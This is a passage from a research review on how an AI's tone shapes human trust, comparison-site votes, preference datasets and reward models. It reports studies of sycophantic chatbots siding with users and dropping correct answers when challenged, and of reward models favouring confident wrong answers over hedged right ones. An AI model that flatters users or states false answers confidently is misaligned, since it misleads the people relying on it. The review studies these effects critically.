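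Relying on Marvin gains points on average only when it is right more than half the time. The same researchers had tested nine models from 2023 on exam questions with four options. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges 32% of the time. At those rates, relying on a boosted answer would gain 0.06 points on average, and relying on a hedged one would lose 0.36. It therefore makes sense to look up the hedged answers, but the small gain from boosted answers hardly justifies the trust people placed in them.

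If a model is right 80% of the time whether or not it hedges, someone who looks up every hedged answer gives up 0.6 points each time. Both situations may arise. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) examined five commercial models in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and found that the models' use of boosters and hedges ranged from perfectly matching correctness to being inversely related to it.

### Learning from mistakes in the game

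People adjusted to Marvin's wording when the game gave them feedback. Each of the three scored versions had 25 participants, who saw Marvin's full answers and learned the outcome of their choice after each of 50 questions. In the calibrated version, boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. Participants made the right choice 97% of the time, and after about 20 rounds they were using the wording almost perfectly.

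In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 questions paired a booster with a wrong answer. Participants relied on 81% of the boosted answers in those rounds, though only 66% were correct. Their success rate rose from 76% in the early rounds to only 86% in the later ones, even though the wording was accurate again. They also became slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, at 9% against 3%, perhaps because they no longer trusted Marvin's wording.

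Underconfidence did less lasting damage. When Marvin hedged five correct answers, participants' success rate fell to 66% in the early rounds but recovered to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, so the results probably overstate how skilful players are. Still, the long recovery from overconfidence resembles what happened to confident witnesses whose errors were exposed.

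A decision to look something up is also different from a low rating. A user might be grateful for a hedge that prevents a mistake, and Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants how good they thought the answers were. Looking things up also took no effort in their study. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displayed uncertainty markings with people who could follow links or search the web. It reports that marking uncertainty at the level of relations within an answer led people to check less and to say they relied more on the AI. Those markings differ from hedged wording, but the result suggests that signs of doubt do not always send people to another source.

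### What people think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, a finer measure than whether people choose to rely on an answer or check it. The questions came from exams and trivia collections, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model.

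The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from its output that users don't normally see. They compared it with people's estimates by measuring how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the available information about which answers were doubtful. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

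A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, tested whether different wording would help. The models presented the same answers as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none, so correctness was fixed. People's estimates rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure", with strong statistical support for all three models. Longer explanations raised the estimates too, but they made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

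Even here, the wording sometimes changed the argument. One exam question concerned two carts that collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity. The long "not sure" version added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who lost confidence because of that objection was responding to a bad argument as well as to the hedge. The versions without an explanation avoid this problem because they contain little beyond "I am not sure that the answer is" and an answer letter.

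Next, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that hedges when it is unsure. People's estimates then followed the models' accuracy more closely. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

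Hedges can also be misplaced. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI must pick it out. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. The AI's move, and therefore its correctness, stayed the same in every version. When participants saw the original messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones.

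The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge whenever the move was wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of right ones. A real model would not know which of its moves were wrong. When the researchers placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty estimate, which detected errors barely better than chance, participants still deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. Descriptions with and without hedges differed by only about two words, so length cannot explain the effect.

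People in these experiments responded to doubt whether or not the model expressed it in the right places. Most of the hedges expressed doubt about the speaker's own knowledge, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people dislike this in human advisers too. The effect of doubt may not be linear, however. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. The experiments in this section don't show how raters would score an answer that gives a range or a probability instead of "I'm not sure".

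### Agreement and warmth

Warm answers often also agree with the user, and most experiments on how much people like friendly chatbots vary warmth and agreement together. But one of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the friendliness of a reply separately from its verdict.

The three experiments were mainly about sycophancy. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where commenters had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Across the experiments, people rated replies that took their side about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more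 and were more willing to use it again.

These comparisons did not hold correctness constant, because the replies gave opposite verdicts. Moral disputes have no agreed correct answers, but participants rated a judgement that the commenters had rejected higher. It is also unclear how much of the gap came from participants liking approval and how much from disliking criticism, because the researchers had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy whatever they thought of flattery.

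The test of warmth was better controlled. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report using GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the more intimate and casual tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same. They divided the warm and neutral versions of both verdicts among 804 participants. The warm style had no significant effect on participants' ratings of the reply's quality, their confidence in the chatbot's abilities or their willingness to use it again.

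Warmth had a significant effect only on moral trust, meaning belief in the chatbot's integrity, and the effect was larger when the reply criticised the user than when it approved. The result was only just significant, but it makes sense, since someone told they behaved badly has more reason to wonder whether the speaker means well.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a counterfactual pair for warmth, and it does not support the idea that friendly wording raises quality ratings by much. However, it could easily have missed a small effect. Its margin of error for sycophancy was about a third of a point either way on a seven-point scale, and the margin for warmth was probably no smaller. Each participant also saw only one reply. Raters who compare a warm answer with a neutral one might notice a difference that does not show up when separate groups score each version.

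The warm style also combined friendliness with informality, and participants who liked one may have disliked the other. As Ulmer and colleagues point out, people often hedge out of politeness, so "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is kinder than "You misunderstood this paragraph" but no less sure. An experimenter who adds hedges to make an answer warmer could accidentally make it sound less confident.

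In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 participants the neutral-style replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants rated the replies labeled as human 0.64 points higher in quality and 1.09 points higher on moral trust. The label did not change how much a sycophantic reply persuaded participants that they were in the right. Findings about human speakers may therefore be a better guide to how chatbot replies influence people than to how people rate those replies.

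### How much agreement people want

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that a chatbot's ratings did not keep improving as it became more sycophantic, which suggests that people don't simply like agreement. They compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic or be strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions and rated it out of 5.

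The accuracy-first version did worst, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76, against 4.41 for the default model, and a trust score of 3.73, against 4.26. People also found it less respectful than the other versions, although it was instructed to remain respectful. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default model, possibly because the default was already agreeable. On three sets of questions in which users stated an opinion, the default model sided with them 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

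In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% correct, the default model with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. Yet people who had talked with the strongly sycophantic version were about as satisfied as those who had talked with the default model. They had discussed topics with no settled answer, so they had little chance to see the model abandon a correct one, and their satisfaction doesn't show that they would accept false answers for the sake of a pleasant conversation. Naveed and Fain also say that their instructions changed agreement and conversational style together, so the accuracy-first version's low ratings could reflect its disagreement, its colder manner or both.

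Too much validation can lower ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived quality rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirming ones and then fell. Warmth ratings peaked with the affirming replies, which were supportive but balanced, and in most conditions excessive flattery made a reply seem less warm. The levels differed in judgement as well as wording, so this experiment did not isolate tone either.

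These findings are consistent if people dislike criticism, welcome some support and gain little from additional support. Cheng and colleagues compared disapproval with approval, a large difference in tone, and found a clear preference for approval. Naveed and Fain's default model already agreed with people most of the time, and making it more sycophantic made no detectable difference. This suggests that raters in preference training might push a critical model towards agreement more strongly than they would push an agreeable model towards flattery. None of these experiments shows that warmth alone would have the same effect.

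### Anxious answers

The evidence on anxious tone is much weaker. Cautious answers received low scores, but none of these experiments separates distress from doubt. Hosking and colleagues came nearest when they asked for answers that were "defensive" as well as uncertain. Under that instruction, Llama 2's reply about sloe gin opened with "Oh my" and expressed worry that someone might get hurt. It also hedged, warned that the drink could be dangerous, and told the user to consult a professional instead of giving a recipe. If raters marked such a reply down, they could have been objecting to the fear, the doubt, the warnings or the missing recipe.

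A proper test would vary distress and hedging independently while keeping the answer the same. For the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres, raters could see a plain answer, a hedged one, a distressed but certain one ("I'm terrified of getting this wrong for you, but I'm certain it's about 90 °C"), and one that is both distressed and hedged. Comparing the plain answer with the distressed but certain one would show the effect of distress without doubt, but a plain answer with "I'm certain" added would be needed to rule out an effect of that phrase. Raters should score accuracy and overall quality separately, since distress might affect them differently. Including wrong answers in each tone would also show whether anxious wording makes people more likely to catch a mistake.

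## Tone in recorded human votes and preference data

Most of the experiments so far used questions that researchers had chosen and participants who knew they were in a study. Votes on public comparison sites come from people asking about whatever they like. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) puts the site's total at more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025.

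However, nobody rewrote these answers to differ only in tone. A cheerful answer may also be longer, come from a better model or contain fewer mistakes, so researchers have to use statistics to separate the effect of tone from these other differences.

### What a regression on votes can show

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to its votes, with one score for each model. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

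P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, z is the difference between their answers in some feature, and γ is that feature's weight in the regression. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Tone can be added to the formula in the same way once a language model has labelled each answer as, for example, cheerful or neutral.

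Li and colleagues found that length mattered more than any kind of formatting. When they controlled for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The weight γ measures a correlation, given whatever controls the researchers chose. Differences between requests can't explain it, because both answers respond to the same request, and neither can differences in overall model quality, because the models' scores account for them. But the quality of a single model's answers also varies, and tone may vary with it. A model might open cheerfully when it can do what the user asked and apologetically when it can't. Voters who vote against the failure would then appear to vote against the apology. Li and colleagues give a similar example for length: an answer that works through a problem step by step is both longer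 and more likely to be good.

Including a score for each model also does little to control for correctness. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model grade the factual accuracy of 256,634 Chatbot Arena answers from 0 to 10. Differences between the models' average grades explained only 9% of the variation, and the rest was among answers from the same model. When they included the grades in their own statistical model of the votes, accuracy was the attribute that users valued most, though style still mattered.

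Grading every answer for accuracy brings these data closer to a comparison of equally correct answers, but this control depends on the grades being right. A second language model agreed with the first on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high in about 81% of cases. If both graders mistake confident wording for accuracy, some of tone's effect will appear in the regression as an effect of accuracy.

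It is also hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. When they tested emojis alone, an answer with one standard deviation more emojis had 8.8% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 3.5% once they accounted for bold text, headers, lists and code blocks. For otherwise evenly matched answers, this is a drop from winning about 52% of votes to about 51%. An estimated effect of cheerfulness could shrink in the same way if researchers controlled for other features common in cheerful answers.

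Correlations still matter for training. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a feature doesn't have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it. A reward model fitted to these votes can pick up anything that predicts them, including an apology, even if voters didn't mind the apology itself.

### Cheerful and hostile answers

In 2025, Arena extended its method to tone and called the result "sentiment control". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's side of each conversation as very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter. "Very positive" meant excited, encouraging and very cheerful, and "positive" meant friendly and supportive, so these labels combine valence with warmth. The negative labels covered dismissive, critical, frustrated,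 angry and sarcastic answers. No label describes a worried or apologetic answer, so the analysis can't measure how voters react to an anxious tone.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%, and neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Arena suggests that some users ask the chatbot to mock them, with requests such as "Roast me", and reward the one that does it properly, which would mean the very negative answers won because they followed instructions.

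The regression added the tone labels and an emoji count to the earlier controls for length and formatting. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose noticeably. In a second version without the formatting controls, positive tone still had a strong positive effect. This second result adds little evidence that tone itself matters, because without those controls the regression can attribute formatting's effect to tone, as happened with emojis on the French site.

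Arena says the adjusted scores isolate a model's "intrinsic quality", but also that the analysis is observational and cheerful answers may simply be better. Zilinskas and colleagues tested a similar claim for their own adjustments, which covered formatting, length and language but not tone. Together, these adjustments moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured capability better. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings side by side. A model that falls after an adjustment for tone may therefore still have deserved its votes.

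The 64% figure probably overstates the appeal of cheerfulness. It comes from sorting votes by label, without adjusting for which models wrote the answers, and newer models tended to be both better and more cheerful. Caoui found that the share of positive answers on the site rose from 12% in mid-2024 to 18% in mid-2025, and that newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were increasingly upbeat.

Caoui also estimated the effect of tone with many more controls, using 85,257 comparisons in English. The regression had a score for each model and accounted for length, formatting and readability. It also allowed preferences to vary by request and by user. The table gives the estimates for an average request. The last column converts each estimate into the share of votes that an answer with that tone would win against a neutral but otherwise identical answer, for a user with average tastes.

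| Tone of the answer | Estimated effect | Share of votes against a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.054 | 51% |
| Negative | −0.337 | 42% |
| Assertive | −0.044 | 49% |
| Tentative | −0.215 | 45% |

On these estimates, a positive tone barely helps. The gap between 51% and 64% arises partly because Caoui's single positive category includes mildly friendly answers. The effect also depends on the kind of request. A simpler regression, which assumed the same tastes for every request, gave positive tone a coefficient of 0.177, or about 54% of votes. The estimate is probably lower when tastes can vary by request because models are cheerful mostly where cheerfulness is welcome, as in casual conversation. For coding requests, Caoui found that a positive tone helped little and sometimes hurt slightly.

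The effect of negative tone changed in the opposite way. In the simpler version, the penalty for negative tone was close to zero (−0.016), but on an average request it was larger than for any other tone. That would fit the explanation about mockery. Only about 2% of answers were negative, and if many of those went to people who wanted to be insulted, the success of those answers would hide how much other users dislike hostility.

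Other preference data can also show a slight lean towards positive tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen and rejected answers were both mostly neutral or positive, and that "joy" was the most common emotion in each group. Joy and love were slightly more common among the chosen answers, and anger among the rejected ones.

### Confidence and doubt

In Caoui's data, tentative answers, with phrases such as "This might help" or "I don't know", tended to do worse whatever the topic. Assertive answers, with confident, directive language such as "You should do X", also did slightly worse than neutral ones. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that annotators rejected hedges but did not favour phrases that express certainty. However, Caoui's assertive category combines confidence with instruction, and a reader may dislike being told what to do but still like an answer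 that sounds sure of its facts.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, seem at first to contradict this, because they found that votes favour confident answers. They took 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the two answers in each. For every trait on a list, it picked the answer that showed the trait more, or said that both or neither did. They then measured how well these picks matched the votes:

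strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotating model picked one answer over the other. In those pairs, p_o is how often its pick matched the human choice, and p_e is the match rate expected by chance, here 0.5. Suppose the model judges one answer more confident in 60 of 100 pairs, and people choose that answer in 35 of those 60. Relevance is 0.6 and κ is about 0.17, so strength is 0.10. If we ignore ties, a strength of 0.10 means the more confident answer won ten more times than it lost in every hundred pairs.

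The table shows the traits most relevant to tone, along with some others for comparison.

| The answer... | Strength in Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | +0.17 |
| is longer | +0.16 |
| is more factually correct | +0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | +0.10 |
| admits its limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |

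Confidence and factual correctness have nearly the same strength, but voters may not care about them equally. Findeis and colleagues tested each trait separately, so the strength measured for confidence includes the effect of any correctness that comes with it, and vice versa. The annotating model may also have labelled some answers more correct because they sounded sure. The researchers call a trait "encouraged" if it correlates with winning, and they do not claim that voters chose it deliberately.

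A strong dislike of a rare trait can also produce a small strength. If answers differ in how much uncertainty they express in only one pair in ten, a strength of −0.05 means the more uncertain answer wins 25% of those pairs. If they differ in every pair, the same strength means it wins 47.5%.

The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Findeis and colleagues asked which answer was more confident, so a plain answer counts as the confident one whenever the other answer hedges. Voters who dislike hedges and are indifferent to boosters would produce a positive strength for confidence. Caoui's separate categories suggest that roughly this happened. This explanation also fits the participants who relied on plain openings as often as on openings with boosters.

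### What different datasets reward

Both of these studies began with a list of features to look for. Movva and colleagues used a method that finds the features itself and applied it to seven datasets. It works in three steps:

1. They converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, to describe these differences. It had 32 features for each dataset and used about four for each pair of answers.
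2. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and described what set the two answers apart. A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the description reliably matched it.
3. They ran a regression of people's choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in length, and converted the result into a change in win rate.

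The change in win rate is an answer's win rate when it has the feature minus its win rate when its rival has it. A change of −14 points therefore means that answers with the feature win roughly 43% of the time and their rivals 57%.

The table lists results on tone from five of the datasets. HH-RLHF is an early set of comparisons that Anthropic released, and PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial subjects. In Community Alignment, people chose among answers that one model had written to reflect diverse values. The Reddit data consist of comments written by people, with upvotes used in place of choices.

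| Dataset | The answer... | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral or uncertain | −8 |
| Reddit | gives a definitive answer | +8 |
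| Community Alignment | says that the answer depends on the person and circumstances | +1 |
| Community Alignment | is optimistic and leaves out social criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 |
| PRISM | offers general emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses affirmation or good wishes | 0 |

In HH-RLHF and PRISM, the feature describes uncertainty that takes the place of an answer, and raters may mainly have minded not getting one. The first three rows therefore do not show that people dislike hedged wording itself. In a rough comparison from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, a definitive answer gained 9 points over hedging or refusing, but tentative language gained 3 points over direct, assertive language. Hedging may therefore count against a response much less when the response still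 gives an answer.

Raters on Reddit and in PRISM seem to disagree about definitive answers, at least partly because they were judging different subjects. PRISM's creators encouraged people to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, where a firm opinion is different from a firm answer about how to fix a leaking tap. PRISM's raters also penalised models by 14 points for not expressing a personal opinion on controversial topics. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage with the subject in a balanced way, which a model could do while being quite confident about the facts.

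The 12-point gain for optimism in Community Alignment partly reflects a preference about content, because an answer that leaves out social criticism differs in what it claims as well as in how it sounds. A single model wrote all the candidate answers in a fairly consistent style, so they vary more in recommendations and values than in tone. People can express a preference for warmth only if the answers they see differ in warmth.

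Each dataset had its own features, so Movva and colleagues also had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each for a common set of features. Preferences still differed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it, which was the largest effect in that dataset. A critical stance that emphasised harms did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment. Findeis and colleagues likewise found that PRISM's raters favoured politer and less casual language than Chatbot Arena's voters did, although both groups favoured confident answers.

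These differences have several possible causes, including who took part, what they wanted to talk about and what instructions they received. Whatever the cause, a developer who combines the datasets, as many do, gets training data that rewards a joke in one part and penalises it in another. If nothing in the context distinguishes the two cases, a reward model will learn some mixture of both preferences.

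These win rates don't show how much correctness people will give up for a tone they like, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. They did so because correctness might dominate people's choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF, for example, comes from conversations that often had no single right answer.

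### One taste or several

Some of the variation comes from the kind of rater. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each judged the same answers. The raters' preferences all ran in the same direction, but they were weakest among experts and strongest for GPT-4 Turbo. For formal language, the strengths were 0.10 and 0.11 for the experts, 0.12 and 0.13 for the non-experts, and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. For length, they were 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for both groups of non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

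Experts and non-experts differed on formality by no more than two samples of the same kind of rater did, and that difference reached 0.02 for some traits. The gap on length is more convincing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI annotators rely on simpler rules of thumb, which a short list of traits can capture more fully. The five traits on which raters differed most concerned length, formatting and formality, so they differed on confidence or friendliness by at most about 0.06. This gives little reason to think that experts are unaffected by a confident tone.

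Evidence that AI judges respond to sentiment differently from people is also weak. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared Chatbot Arena votes with the verdicts of seven judge models. All seven seemed to differ from people in this way, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested.

Individual users appear to differ much more than the average effect suggests. Caoui estimated an average effect of 0.054 for positive tone, with a standard deviation of 0.432 across users. If tastes follow a bell curve, as his model assumes, about 55% of users prefer a positive answer to a neutral one on an average request. A user one standard deviation above the average would choose the positive answer about 62% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below would choose it about 41% of the time.

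Users disagree more about emojis. The average effect was only 0.093, but the standard deviation was 1.176, so an average near zero can come from strong preferences that cancel out. By the same calculation, a user whose liking for emojis is one standard deviation above average picks the answer that has them 78% of the time, while a user one standard deviation below average picks it 25% of the time.

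Caoui found that the value of tone, formatting and readability varied more between users than between requests. Users largely agreed on how much they valued a model's intelligence, but its importance varied with the request.

Fradkin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating a service that generates ten answers from different models and shows the user the best one. Choosing based on the request alone beat a fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the time. Adding knowledge of the user's tastes raised this to 65%. These tastes covered accuracy, length and formatting as well as tone. The simulation also assumed that its estimates of users' preferences were correct, so the 65% is a prediction that has not been tested with live users.

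Estimating individual taste requires many votes from the same person, and these are scarce. The 2025 Chatbot Arena data identify users only within a single session, so the estimated spread depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to avoid this by ranking models separately for each of 115 frequent voters. The average correlation between a voter's own ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula, but 0.43 with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

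They interpret this as evidence that most people's preferences differ greatly from the consensus. But the voters averaged about 59 requests each across 20 models, so a typical voter saw each model only about six times. Rankings from so few comparisons would differ from the consensus even if everyone had the same taste. Two methods applied to the same votes also gave very different results, which suggests that much of the disagreement is noise.

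Movva and colleagues could measure disagreement more directly in Community Alignment because some of its annotators made hundreds of choices. The most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A focus on emotions and empathy was among the least divisive features. Its effect averaged close to zero and varied little between annotators. That feature concerns what the answer discusses more than how warm it sounds, so this result doesn't show that people agree about warmth.

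People seem to share a dislike of doubt, especially when it replaces an answer, but they seem to differ on which mood they prefer. Caoui's estimates imply that about 80% of users prefer a neutral answer to a tentative one on an average request, while 55% prefer a positive answer to a neutral one. Both figures are imprecise, but the datasets show a similar pattern. Evasive answers lost votes in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and PRISM, while informality and jokes gained votes in some places and lost them in others. A reward model trained on everyone's votes together would probably learn to penalise hedging fairly consistently, and would also learn a mild preference for cheerfulness that nearly half of users may not share.

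## Controlled tests of reward models

Reward models are much easier to test than people. Researchers can change one phrase in an answer, have the model score both versions, and repeat this for thousands of questions without earlier questions affecting later scores. This lets them isolate the effect of tone, which they can't do with recorded votes. But outside researchers can only test downloadable reward models, and companies rarely publish the ones behind their main chatbots, so the results may not hold for those.

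### Doubt in labels, scores and models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the bias against hedges at three stages of training. They began with four preference datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones, so annotators did not favour extra certainty. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones.

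The researchers then used that reward model to score responses to questions about capital cities, built from 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps mean that a hedged statement would lose to a plain one more than 99% of the time and to a boosted one about 94% of the time. The bias against hedges is much weaker in the labels, but the answers in those datasets also differ in content, length and quality, which can hide an effect that becomes obvious when little else changes.

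Zhou and colleagues also compared language models before and after training on human feedback. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained with feedback used more boosters than hedges. The reward model gave plain statements the highest scores, but most of the prompts asked the models to say how certain they were. That left them mainly with a choice between a booster and a hedge, and the booster scored better.

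OpenAI and Meta trained these language models with their own reward models, not OpenAssistant's. The results from the three stages are in the same direction, but they do not show one bias passing through a single training process.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) left the text of the answers unchanged and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end. The answers came from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. An instruction before the question explained the scale. The researchers mainly tested ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preference pairs that can also score answers.

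Both models consistently favoured an answer with a high confidence score over the same answer with a low one. This is reasonable for the better answers, which deserve confidence, but the models did the same for the worse ones. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the worse answer won much more often than it had without scores.

The text of the answer did not change, so a rewriting error cannot explain this result. But a number on a separate line is more a label than a tone, and few users see one. Preference datasets also rarely include such numbers, so the models probably did not learn this preference from direct examples. Leng and colleagues then retrained reward models to favour low numbers on worse answers.

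### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

A preference for direct wording is most harmful when it makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in five open reward models. Three came from Skywork, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was the older OpenAssistant model used in the capital-city test, built on the language model DeBERTa. The questions covered grade-school mathematics, the MMLU exams, trivia with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BIG-bench).

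The researchers wrote each answer in a direct form, "The answer is X", and in a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible combinations like this:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

In this order, right answers rank above wrong ones whatever the wording. A hedge may lower the score of a right answer, because it makes the reader doubt something true, and may raise the score of a wrong one, because it warns the reader. The order allows hedged and unhedged versions of an answer to tie, so a reward model that ignored hedges would also satisfy it.

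A short calculation shows what the order would encourage in a language model trained on the scores. Let a be the points that a right answer loses by hedging, b the points that a wrong answer gains, and p the chance that the model's answer is right. Then:

average gain from hedging = (1 − p)b − pa

If a and b are both positive, hedging scores higher on average than a direct answer whenever p is below b/(a + b). When a equals b, the model does best by hedging if it is more likely wrong than right. If b is negative, hedging loses points on wrong answers as well, so a direct answer scores higher on average however unsure the model is.

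For most of these reward models, b was negative on nearly every set of questions. Skywork's top model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in only 0.7% of cases in mathematics, 2.4% on MMLU, 8.3% on PlausibleQA and 10.0% on BIG-bench. The one exception was the Allen Institute's model, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA but only 5.6% of the time in mathematics. Whether a reward model scores hedged answers higher can therefore depend on the kind of question.

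Fein and colleagues then paired a right answer with a wrong one stated directly and counted how often the right answer scored higher. Hedging the right answer lowered this accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table's second column averages the results for the four sets of questions, counting each set equally, and the last column shows the effect of a repair explained below.

| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong one | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Accuracy lost after repair (points) |
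|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Three of the five models scored a right answer with a hedge below a wrong answer without one more often than not. Some of these errors reflect limited accuracy rather than a penalty for hedging, because none of the models always identified the right answer. When both answers were direct, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, was accurate about 73% of the time (the sum of the second and third columns). The DeBERTa model was accurate about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so its small penalty is not a sign of fairness because its accuracy had little room to fall.

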